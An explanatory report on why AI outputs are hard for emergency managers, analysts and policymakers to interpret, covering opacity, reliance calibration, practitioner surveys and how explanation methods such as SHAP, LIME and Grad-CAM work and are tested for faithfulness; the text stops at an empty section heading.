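# Explainable AI for Non-Specialists in Crisis Operations: What Explanations and Training Can and Cannot Do

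## What makes an AI system a black box to the people who use it in a crisis?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops techniques meant to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. Crisis operations are the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from events such as floods, wildfires, earthquakes and epidemics. Emergency services, weather offices, aid agencies and ministries now act on AI outputs in this work, and many of the people who do so are emergency managers, dispatchers, forecasters, analysts and officials rather than AI specialists.

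SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, defines an emergency as an imminent, serious situation of a kind that recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare for it. A crisis is a severe threat to a society's values or functioning that requires an immediate response under deep uncertainty. In practice the two overlap. Time is short, several organisations share authority, and power or phone lines may be down, which limits how long anyone can question a computer's output.

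Most of these systems use machine learning. An algorithm adjusts internal numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit a large set of past examples, so no programmer writes out the rules. The result is a model, and the practitioner receives its output in some finished form.

A hazard forecast may be a line on a map showing the predicted track of a tropical cyclone over the coming days. For a damage map, software compares satellite or drone pictures from before and after an earthquake and colours each building by its apparent damage, so a planner who sees a red block sends engineers there first. An emergency-call alert appears on a dispatcher's screen while the caller is still talking, to warn of a possible cardiac arrest, for instance. A vulnerability ranking orders places by how badly a disaster would hurt the people in them. The United Nations Development Programme's *Digital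 Social Vulnerability Index 2023* (2025) used machine learning and geographic data to identify the most and least vulnerable communities in Burkina Faso. A chatbot summary is written by a language model, an AI system that generates text, and might condense a night's field reports into half a page. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes DisasterResponseGPT, a language model that drafts whole response plans within seconds for a person to check.

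Mistakes in some of these outputs can be found sooner than in others. Forecasters can check a cyclone forecast against the actual weather within days, and an engineer on the street can correct a damage map. A reader can check a summary against the field reports, but only by doing the reading that the summary was meant to save. SAPEA points out that there is no direct measurement of vulnerability to compare a ranking with, so errors in the ranking may never be found.

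### Secrecy, technical knowledge and scale

A black box is a system whose user sees inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one leads to the other. So a call-alert system may be a black box to the dispatcher and much less of one to the engineer who built it. In a 2016 analysis that later writers still use as their starting point, Jenna Burrell separates three causes of opacity in machine learning.

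One reason is secrecy. A company or state agency may choose not to disclose what data its system uses or how the system weighs them. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,179 products from 717 companies. They found that most companies publish no prices, that buyers have little standardised information about performance, and that verifiable assurance about how a vendor governs its AI is rare. Some of this information is probably missing because nobody has run the tests that would produce it, which is not secrecy in Burrell's sense.

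Another cause is the user's lack of technical knowledge. Reading code and model documentation is a specialist skill that a fire chief has no reason to have learned. Burrell calls this lack "technical illiteracy", but the term is too narrow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which takes its examples from the military, argues that a system can be understandable in principle but not in practice, because of human limits other than illiteracy. Even a dispatcher with a degree in statistics cannot study a model during a call about a child who has stopped breathing.

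The remaining cause is scale. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of medical AI, describes a "cognitive mismatch" between models, which optimise over a very large number of quantities at once, and people, who do not reason that way. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Reading out 100 billion of them at one per second would take over 3,000 years. It would also reveal little, because a single parameter seldom stands for anything a person has a word for. Models that classify satellite images are usually far smaller, but even their millions of parameters are too many to follow by hand. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) observes that, with current systems, even full access to a model's parameters may not show why it produced a given output.

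All three causes can be present in one product. The vendor of a call-alert system may keep its training recordings confidential, the dispatcher may not know what a neural network is, and the vendor's engineers may be unable to trace why the system flagged one call but not another. Burrell separated the causes because each calls for a different remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this reasoning for AI governance. Secrecy can be addressed through contract terms, disclosure laws and outside audits, and a lack of knowledge through training or outputs in the user's vocabulary. Scale can be addressed, if at all, by using simpler models or methods that summarise what a complex model did.

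An explanation method could therefore help with two of the causes, lack of technical knowledge and scale, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) also concludes. It does little about secrecy. Explaining why the software coloured one building red does not disclose which cities' buildings the vendor trained it on, or how often it was wrong in tests. Even with the first two causes, help is not certain. If the explanation is a statistical chart, the fire chief cannot read that either, and any summary of millions of operations that fits on a screen leaves out nearly all of them.

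### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to explain to a user how a system reached its output. The first is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For example, a flood rule might give points for rainfall upstream, wet soil and a high river, and issue a warning when the total passes ten. A duty officer could redo the sum on paper, see that the soil score pushed the total past ten, and object that the soil sensor has been broken since March.

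The other way is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. A common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output. For a flood warning, it might assign 60% to upstream rainfall, 25% to soil moisture and 15% to river level. The points in the simple rule are the calculation itself. These percentages can look much the same on screen, but they come from a second calculation about the model, which can be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did, regardless of how convincing it sounds. A duty officer can't judge faithfulness by looking at the 60%. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), which examines what people harmed by an AI system would have to prove in court, predicts that opacity will remain a serious obstacle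 for them despite interpretable designs and post hoc methods.

SAPEA reports on a study that ranked Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability in two ways, using the same data. INFORM, an index developed at the European Commission, combines a small number of indicators that experts chose on theoretical grounds. The alternative used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that weights indicators according to how they tend to rise and fall together. Many communes that ranked as most vulnerable under INFORM ranked as least vulnerable under the statistical method, and vice versa. The comparison classes the statistical method, but not INFORM, as a black box.

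Principal component analysis is simple by the standards of modern AI. Its results are weighted sums that a statistician could write out. It is a black box mostly because an aid official may never have met the technique, and also because the weights come out of the data with no stated reason behind them. Its scale hardly matters. INFORM's openness lets an official find the weight that put a commune near the bottom of the list and dispute it. That openness doesn't show that INFORM's ranking is better. According to the same comparison, INFORM counts overlapping indicators twice, a flaw the statistical method avoids.

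Even users who understand how a model works may not know whether it will be right today. One reason is domain shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. A flood model that does well in one river basin may fail in the next, where the hydrology and sensors differ, and a changing climate can cause the same problem in the original basin. Crises make this worse because they are rare, so the past examples contain few of them. There has been some progress, and SAPEA cites work on forecasting tropical cyclones of a strength that hardly appears in the record. A model can at least indicate its uncertainty by giving a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event occurs. For example, floods should occur on about 70% of the days for which the model gives a 70% chance of flooding. Current models tend to be overconfident under domain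 shift, when users most need accurate probabilities.

### Trust, reliance and 100 recommendations

A practitioner who cannot see how a system works still has to decide whether to act on its output. Research on this problem is older than modern AI and began with autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in automation* that trust guides people's reliance on a system when complexity makes full understanding impractical. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust can rest on performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). A black box hides the process, and an explanation is meant to reveal part of it. With or without an explanation, people can still judge the system on its past performance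 if someone has kept a record.

People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Asking dispatchers how much they trust a system therefore does not show how they use it. A forecaster may trust a model but have no time to run it, and a dispatcher may distrust an alert system but follow it because the protocol requires it. General attitudes towards automation are also a poor guide to behaviour. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

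People can rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called "misuse" and "disuse". The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system that took them off course until they ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. False alarms often lead to disuse, and they can easily outnumber correct alerts when the event is rare. Suppose 10 callers in 1,000 have a cardiac arrest, and an alert system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other 990. It will raise about 58 alerts, of which 9 are real. After a month of this, a dispatcher might understandably, but mistakenly, stop looking at the alerts.

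Current research applies these ideas to single pieces of advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, means avoiding both errors. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. But a person can also weigh everything available and still follow wrong advice.

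If an AI gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right, rejecting any of the 20 wrong ones produces a right decision, because there are only two answers.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows selectively | 70 | 8 | 82 | 12.5% | 40% |
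| Follows 78 at random (average) | 62.4 | 15.6 | 66.8 | 22% | 78% |
| Perfectly calibrated | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The selective user rejects 10 recommendations that were right and 12 that were wrong, and so makes two more correct decisions than the user who follows everything. The user in the third row also follows 78 recommendations but does far worse, because that user chooses blindly which ones to reject. How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly object to praising people who accept everything from an accurate system, since these people score well but are merely complying.

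Still, it is hard to do better than following every recommendation. Overriding the AI improves results only when a person rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones, and a more accurate AI makes fewer wrong ones to reject. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right and the selective user made errors at the same rates, they would reject about 12 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones. They would finish with about 86 right decisions, compared with 95 if they had followed every recommendation.

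Counting mistakes also gives each one equal weight, but mistakes in a crisis rarely do equal harm. In the earlier example of the AI that is right 80 times, the selective user makes 18 mistakes, 10 by rejecting good advice and 8 by accepting bad advice, while the obedient user makes 20, all by accepting bad advice. If rejecting good advice does at least a quarter more harm than accepting bad advice, as it might when the advice is to evacuate, the obedient user's mistakes do less harm in total.

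Experimenters can fill in such a table only for tasks with known answers, and they must also distinguish following the AI from happening to agree with it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could compare the two answers. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, and only two tested people with experience of the field or of AI.

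## Why can emergency managers, analysts and policymakers often not interpret AI outputs?

Experiments on AI advice seldom recruit practitioners, so researchers learn about practitioners mostly by asking them. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026. The 49 participants came from 37 government, non-profit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. They named 40 promising uses for AI, but many doubted the accuracy of current models, and some feared being unable to understand or challenge actions other organisations took based on AI.

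*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study drawing on workshops with American emergency managers, describes most of them as cautious, for reasons including bias, a lack of transparency and the "black box" itself. The university also surveyed emergency managers across the United States about their willingness to use AI (*Can AI tools help in an emergency?*, 2024). Greenberg and Anderson infer from that research that emergency managers are less likely than the general public to use AI for decisions, and that practical concerns deter them more than general fear does.

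Self-reports like these are good evidence of what practitioners want and worry about, but they can't show whether explanations would improve anyone's decisions. A dispatcher who asks for explanations in a workshop may ignore them on shift, or may find them convincing when the advice is wrong. Only an experiment comparing decisions made with and without explanations can show whether they help.

Whether practitioners mention explainability also depends on what they are asked. In discussions of trust, they bring up the black box. When Aspen Digital asked experts how they would choose an AI product, they most often mentioned its performance, followed by cost and user support. The resulting list of 14 criteria doesn't include whether the user can see how the system reached its output. In Lee and See's terms, these experts wanted to judge a system by its performance more than by its process. They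 may have thought this preference through, or they may have it only because few vendors have ever offered them a useful explanation.

The choice of participants may also limit these findings. Aspen Digital's workshops are part of an initiative the Markle Foundation launched to promote AI in emergency management, so they may have attracted people who already liked the idea. All of these studies are American, and a European civil protection service with a national headquarters, or an aid agency working in several languages, may have different problems.

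### What buyers can find out about a product

Jensen and colleagues compiled their product catalogue, which comes from the same initiative, between October 2025 and March 2026. They searched the web, company databases and exhibitor lists, used language models to collect the details, and had software and human reviewers check them. They tested none of the 1,179 products and relied almost entirely on public information, so the catalogue contains what a very diligent buyer could learn and over-represents companies with a strong online presence.

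Such a buyer would learn little about how the AI was built and checked. For fewer than 1% of the products, Jensen and colleagues found a claim by the vendor to follow either of two leading standards for managing AI responsibly. Independent auditors can certify a company under one of them, ISO/IEC 42001. The other, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no certification, so nobody outside the company can confirm a claim to follow it. Even a certificate would cover how the company manages its AI, not how often its flood model misses a flood. Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or in several countries, but wide use is not evidence of good performance.

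Many of the products were not designed for disasters. About 25% were purpose-built for emergency management and another 24% had some record of use in it, while 48% were general tools that might be useful. Jensen and colleagues point out that a general tool can still be the better one, but its user must also judge whether the model handles the language and conditions of a crisis. American responders, for example, number incidents from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex, whereas hurricane categories rise with severity. A summariser that treated a Type 1 incident as minor would produce a fluent but wrong sentence, and an official new to the job might not notice.

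The user's own data can also cause errors. About 44% of the products need continuous data from the user, and another 48% need a file, a location or a typed request each time. If an alert system fails to warn a new housing estate, the emergency manager cannot tell from the output alone whether the model is at fault or the agency has not updated its contact list since the estate was built.

Most vendors publish help pages or manuals, and a little more than half offer structured courses, but 68% do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. Someone who gets a puzzling result at night may have only the manual, which many agencies do not have time to read.

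### Agencies with one employee or none

Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) surveyed 7,164 local agencies in the United States between August 2024 and March 2025. It received responses from 1,689 of them (23.6%) and from 37 states. Of the local agencies, 57% had at most one full-time employee and 22% had no permanent staff. Most of the officials in charge (56%) had other professional duties, often in the fire service or the police.

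The survey probably understates how short-staffed agencies are, because those serving fewer than 50,000 people, which have the fewest staff, responded at about half the rate of those serving more than 500,000 (19.8% against 40.8%). One respondent wrote that "we're mostly just trying to keep our heads above water". Administrative work alone took up 21% of staff time on average. Staff would have to fit reading a ten-minute explanation of an AI output around this workload.

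Agencies also lack money and skills. In Jensen and colleagues' analysis of the Argonne data, agencies named a lack of funding and limited staff expertise or training as the two main obstacles to adopting any technology. In small jurisdictions, 39% of agencies could not get access to AI. States have often supplied local agencies with other technology, but only 3% of state agencies shared AI resources with local or tribal ones. The survey closed in March 2025, and access has very likely grown since.

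*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte et al., 2025) describes three exercises that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran in spring 2025 in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. Emergency managers, firefighters, police officers, hospital staff and others designed imaginary tools and discussed what would stop people from using them. The most common deal-breaker was a lack of "technology literacy", by which participants meant knowing how to use a particular tool's interface. They also said that staff hesitate to use tools they see only during an emergency.

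The participants wanted something more modest than the technical knowledge in Burrell's account of opacity, and none of them asked to read code. A duty officer who does not know whether an amber square means moderate damage or low certainty cannot interpret the map, and a sentence in the legend would help more than an explanation of the neural network. The participants had volunteered or came from the laboratory's contacts, and the exercises dealt with reducing risks before a disaster, so the findings may understate how hard a tool is to use during one.

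### Emergency managers: probabilities and chatbots

An emergency manager usually gets the output directly and often has to act on it without a second opinion. Even a simple probability can mislead. Suppose a map gives each of ten villages a 10% chance of flooding tonight, and the manager has to decide whether to call in a rescue crew. If the villages flood independently, the chance that at least one will flood is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they lie on the same stretch of river and always flood together, the chance is 10%. The map would look the same in both cases, so the manager can't tell from it which figure is closer to the truth.

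Emergency managers can learn only slowly from experience to correct such misreadings, because checking whether probabilities are calibrated takes dozens of similar forecasts, and an official in a quiet county may see only a few in a career. None of the workshops or exercises described here tested how well emergency managers read probabilities, so it is not known how common these mistakes are.

Chatbots present a different problem, since their output is plain prose that anyone can read. Aspen Digital's participants mentioned using language models more often than any other kind of AI, for research, translation, note-taking and drafting plans. Some used a model their organisation had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Those who used chatbots unofficially told Greenberg and Anderson that they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how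 the provider stored their data. This is sensible, but it means the chatbot answers without the agency's unpublished plans or latest field reports.

Grist, an American news outlet, reported in October 2026 that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but the experts it interviewed were sure that many staff use it anyway. Their view is informed opinion, since people hide unofficial use and nobody has counted it. Unofficial use matters for interpretation because an agency cannot test a tool it does not know about, write guidance for it or record its mistakes. Participants from organisations without an approved model worried particularly that less experienced colleagues would miss errors and base decisions on them.

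Grist reported one such error. Hurricane Isaias had made landfall on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, and an emergency manager in an Alabama county wanted local leaders to focus on the danger. The manager asked a chatbot for help and published the resulting graphic, which was wrong. It showed where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind. Grist heard the story second-hand from Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and had received a call from a meteorologist. The article does not name the county or describe any harm.

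A chatbot can draw what looks like an authoritative forecast map without running a weather model. Recognising the mistake took knowledge of storms rather than of language models. An explanation of how the chatbot produced the graphic might have warned the manager that it was not based on a forecast, but a label giving the source of the data would have done the same. The manager also had a message in mind before he asked, and according to Myers, the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

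Grist also describes a case where the user is better able to judge the output. A county in New Mexico had sent a misspelt flood alert that did not name its sender or the area at risk. Jeannette Sutton, who researches disaster warnings at the University at Albany, asked a model from the company EM1 to rewrite it. The new version named the county, left blanks for the flooded location and the evacuation area, and told people not to walk or drive through floodwater. Sutton considered it far better, but she is not neutral, since EM1 used her research to train the model.

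The original alert also said that a local park was open to RVs (motorhomes and caravans), but the new version left this out. An emergency manager who knew why that detail was there could restore it in seconds without understanding how the model worked. Someone new to the job and busy with phone calls might not notice the omission.

### Analysts: vouching for someone else's model

An analyst passes the output on to others and has to vouch for it. Many agencies have only one employee, who is both the analyst and the emergency manager. Larger agencies can separate the two jobs. One organisation in Aspen Digital's workshops has an experienced planner check a language model's assessments of its plans before anyone uses those assessments.

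To vouch for a result, an analyst needs to know how the system performed in tests. For example, software might mark 1,000 buildings as destroyed after an earthquake. If 70% of the buildings it marked in earlier tests were destroyed, about 700 of these probably are. If it found 80% of the destroyed buildings in those tests, the true total is nearer to 700 ÷ 0.8, or 875. An analyst with both percentages can correct the count and say how rough it is, provided the test conditions resembled those in this city. If the vendor has not disclosed the percentages, the analyst can only report 1,000 or refuse to give a count.

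Participants in the Nashua exercise ran into the same difficulty. They told Betzsold and colleagues that checking data is already hard and that information from a black box makes it harder. They then designed a dashboard that would use predictive models to assess the accuracy of incoming information, but objected that people would pass on its results without understanding how it had validated them or that AI results can vary. Somebody might also manipulate the validation scores. An analyst using such a dashboard would have to vouch for two models instead of one.

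Analysts can check AI outputs by hand, but this is slow, and checking only a small sample can easily miss errors. Suppose a chatbot condenses a night's field reports into 200 statements, of which 5% are wrong. An analyst who picks 20 at random and spends five minutes tracing each to its source will need 100 minutes. There is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 are correct, in which case the analyst could in good faith vouch for a summary that contains ten errors.

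### Policymakers: summaries without their uncertainty

A mayor, minister or senior official may never see the model's output, only a briefing on it. Each person who shortened that briefing had reasons to leave out the qualifications, so a range becomes a single number and a probability becomes a word such as "likely".

British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale to limit this problem, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10–20%. The phrase is precise to someone who knows the scale, but it can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose that evacuating a valley costs 1 million euros and would prevent 10 million euros' worth of harm if a flood came. At a 10% chance of flooding, staying put also costs 1 million euros on average, so evacuating is cheaper whenever the chance is higher than that. If a model puts the chance at 15%, the analyst correctly writes that flooding is "highly unlikely",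 and the minister reasonably takes this to mean that no evacuation is needed, even though evacuating would cost less on average.

AI adds another kind of doubt, about how reliable the model itself is. A briefing may show the same 15% chance of flooding whether the model behind it has been tested on that river for years or not at all. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, draws on seven months of research across British intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and government departments. It found that AI could worsen the uncertainty and bias already present in intelligence work, and could make it difficult for analysts to evaluate and communicate the limits of what they report. One of its recommendations was a standard vocabulary for uncertainty that comes from AI.

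Intelligence analysts are specialists with an established scale for probability, which few county offices have, and their readers are used to incomplete and disputed evidence. If uncertainty is hard to convey in those conditions, it is unlikely to be easier when a part-time emergency manager briefs a town council.

The number of people between the model and the decision also varies. According to Argonne National Laboratory, 72% of local emergency management chiefs report directly to their jurisdiction's chief executive. Large and urban jurisdictions are more likely to have two or three levels of reporting, so the places that can afford analysts also tend to have more people who might leave out a caveat. In a declared emergency, some agencies let the emergency manager brief the chief executive directly. The executive can then ask how uncertain the model's output is, though the manager may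 not know.

Policymakers also decide which tools their agencies may use. Deloitte's *National Risk Study 2025* (2025) surveyed 55 state and territorial emergency management agencies, of which 42 responded. In a poster about the study, Haseley, Roy Basu and colleagues (2026) quote one interviewee as saying "we're still trying to figure out how to even use AI". The interviewee's agency was hesitating because its state legislature had not yet decided what it would allow.

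## How do explanation methods work, and do they describe the model correctly?

Software usually explains a single output of a complex model by estimating how much each input contributed, highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most, naming a change to the inputs that would have altered the output, or showing similar past cases. These explanations are normally post hoc, so they can describe the model incorrectly.

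### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known feature attribution method. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the team members and its output as the winnings.

Suppose a flood model uses two inputs, upstream rainfall and river level, and gives an 80% chance of flooding tonight. To divide the credit for this forecast between the inputs, SHAP uses the model's output without one or both of them. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in values from a set of reference cases, called the baseline, and averages the outputs. Suppose the baseline is every day of the past ten years, and the average forecast is 10% when neither of tonight's inputs is used, 30% with rainfall alone and 40% with river level alone.

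Rainfall's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Added first, rainfall raises the forecast by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. Added after river level, it raises the forecast by 40 points, from 40% to 80%. SHAP averages the two and credits rainfall with 30 points. River level adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after rainfall, so SHAP credits it with 40. Together the credits total 70 points, the difference between the baseline of 10% and tonight's forecast of 80%.

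The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the credit for input j, and n is the number of inputs. S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average output when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j, which is always one half when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change in average output when j is added to S. With 24 inputs there are about 16.8 million sets to evaluate, so SHAP software usually evaluates only a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

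The credit also depends on the baseline. If the vendor uses only wet-season days as reference cases, rain is common and the river is often high in those cases, so the average forecasts are higher, but tonight's forecast does not change.

| | All-year baseline | Wet-season baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with neither input known | 10% | 50% |
| Forecast with rainfall only | 30% | 55% |
| Forecast with river level only | 40% | 75% |
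| Forecast with both | 80% | 80% |
| Credit for rainfall | 30 points | 5 points |
| Credit for river level | 40 points | 25 points |

"Rainfall: 5 points" means that tonight's rain raises the forecast 5 points above what ordinary wet-season rain would give. A duty officer who doesn't know that baseline could conclude that the model hardly uses rainfall, and ignore a message that the rain gauge has failed. But if rainfall values from the whole year replaced tonight's, the forecast would drop from 80% to an average of 40%. Two counties that run the same model with different baselines could also disagree about what is driving the danger, even when their weather and forecasts are identical. A label such as "compared with an average wet-season day" would prevent both mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that they all depend on assumptions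 such as the choice of baseline, and that an attribution published without stating them is "an underdetermined quantity".

Designers must also choose how to fill in the missing values. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual options. The interventional version draws the missing values from the baseline without regard to the known ones, so it may pair tonight's cloudburst with a river level from a drought, a combination absent from the model's training data. The observational version draws only on cases that match the known inputs. This avoids such combinations but can credit an input the model never uses, because that input rises and falls with one it does use.

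LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of tonight's inputs, runs the model on each and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula's slopes are the explanation. A slope might show that the chance of flooding rises by 2 percentage points for every extra 10 millimetres of rain. LIME estimates how fast the forecast changes as rainfall changes, while SHAP estimates how much tonight's rainfall contributed compared with the baseline. Both may appear on screen as a bar labelled "rainfall".

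### Heat maps, counterfactuals and past cases

Software for images draws heat maps, because a list of credits for a million pixels would be too long to read. Grad-CAM, a common way to make these maps, works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image one kind of pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for "destroyed building" would respond to a change in each grid, weights the grids by that amount, adds them up and lays the result over the image.

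The analyst has some reason to accept the label if the hottest patch covers a collapsed roof, and some reason to doubt it if the patch covers the shadow of a crane. But the map only shows where the model responded. It doesn't show whether the model responded to rubble or to the blue tarpaulin beside it. The map is also coarse. One common design reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If each pixel covers half a metre of ground, a cell is 16 metres across, which is wider than many houses.

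A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a system would not have issued a flood warning if the river had been 40 centimetres lower. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the lower level. There is usually more than one counterfactual. In this example, 25 millimetres less rain might also have prevented the warning. Someone has to decide which one the software displays, and an officer who sees only the river level may not think to question the rainfall figure.

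Software can also search its records for the most similar past cases and show how they turned out. A forecaster might see five earlier nights with their rainfall, river levels and floods. Users need no statistical training to read these cases, and the outcomes actually happened. But users seldom see the formula that measures similarity, and it may ignore something important, such as a levee built since. In an unprecedented event, even the most similar past case may be very different from the present one.

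### SHAP and wildfire forecasts

Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Insight*, tried SHAP on wildfire prediction. They trained and tested five types of model on 25,722 cases from the Mediterranean and 1,248 from California. Each Mediterranean case has 24 inputs, including air temperature, soil moisture and distance from roads, covering the 30 days before the forecast day. The most accurate model, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots), was right in 87.5% of the Mediterranean test cases.

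Temperature inputs received the most credit in both regions. In addition to temperature, humidity mattered in the Mediterranean and the season mattered in California. The neural networks gave most weight to the last few days. Vu and colleagues drew the SHAP credits as coloured dots along a timeline so that emergency planners and policymakers could follow them. They report no test of these charts with practitioners, so the study does not show that a fire chief would read them correctly or make better decisions with them.

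The charts also cover only fires that the model predicted correctly, not missed fires or false alarms, the cases in which a fire chief would most want to know what went wrong. Daytime and night-time land surface temperature were among the most influential inputs, but about a third of their values were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with averages. When a chart shows that land surface temperature drove a forecast, the reader can't tell whether the value was a satellite measurement or an average.

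Vu and colleagues checked the credits by retraining the Transformer on the ten inputs with the most credit, and again on the ten with the least. The first version was right 83.9% of the time and the second 80.1%, compared with 87.2% for a version trained on all 24. So the inputs with more credit carry more information about fires. But each retrained version is a new model, and its accuracy is only indirect evidence of how the original one worked. Inputs with low credit are also not necessarily irrelevant, since the ten that SHAP ranked lowest were enough to predict most cases correctly.

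### Tests of faithfulness

The researchers were also reassured because SHAP's results mostly agreed with what scientists know about wildfires. Advocates often link explanation to trust in this way. The Civil Protection Knowledge Network, an EU platform, summarises a 2025 paper which argues that explanations build trust in AI for geoscience and encourage its adoption. But an explanation that describes the model incorrectly could have the same effect if it looked sensible.

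Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) object in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a model may not use the strategy that makes physical sense to a scientist, and that scientists differ about what makes sense. For instance, a fire model might have learned to recognise the time of year from the pattern of missing satellite data. An explanation that attributed its predictions to heat would then look more plausible than an accurate one.

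Two recent definitions replace plausibility with something researchers can test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The credits must predict how the output changes when the inputs change, and those changes must be of a kind the model's training prepared it for. SHAP's pairing of a cloudburst with a drought-level river would probably fail the second condition. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures whether an explanation lets an evaluator predict the model's behaviour in new cases. For example, a fire chief who learns that wind drove today's alert should be able to guess what the model will do on a calm day.

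Mamalakis and colleagues tested explanation methods on a task where they knew the correct attribution in advance. They generated 65-by-65-pixel images containing outlines of circles and squares, and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels. Pixels in circles count towards the answer "circles", and pixels in squares count against it. The network learned from 450,000 images and classified more than 99% of another 50,000 correctly, so large errors in a heat map most likely came from the explanation method rather than the network.

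Researchers have found several faults in popular methods. Some did not separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Some produced noisy maps, because in deep networks the measured effect of a tiny change can vary erratically from one input to the next. Others assigned no importance to any input whose value was zero. This fault could matter a great deal in crisis work. In the Californian wildfire data, 91% of daily rainfall values are zero, so such a method, applied to the raw figures, would assign no importance to the absence of rain in any fire forecast. SHAP avoids the problem because it compares each value with the baseline.

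An earlier benchmark from the same group, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), found that gradient-based methods may be good at measuring how sensitive an output is to each input, but that this is different from measuring how much each input contributed to the output. Images of circles and squares are much simpler than images of a damaged city, so a method that does well on them may still fail on rubble. There is little reason to trust a method that fails even on these simple images.

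In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test heat maps without knowing what a correct one looks like. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards, until nothing it had learned remained. A heat map that describes the model should then change completely. They also compared heat maps from networks trained on the correct labels with those from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from.

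Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that combines it with another method to give a sharper picture, failed. Its maps barely changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers. With Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. The maps from the failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without using a trained model. On a photograph of an earthquake zone, an edge detector would trace every broken wall, and an analyst might easily mistake those outlines for evidence of how the damage model works.

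The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. If a method passes, its heat map depends on the model in some way but may still be inaccurate.

### Disagreement between explanations

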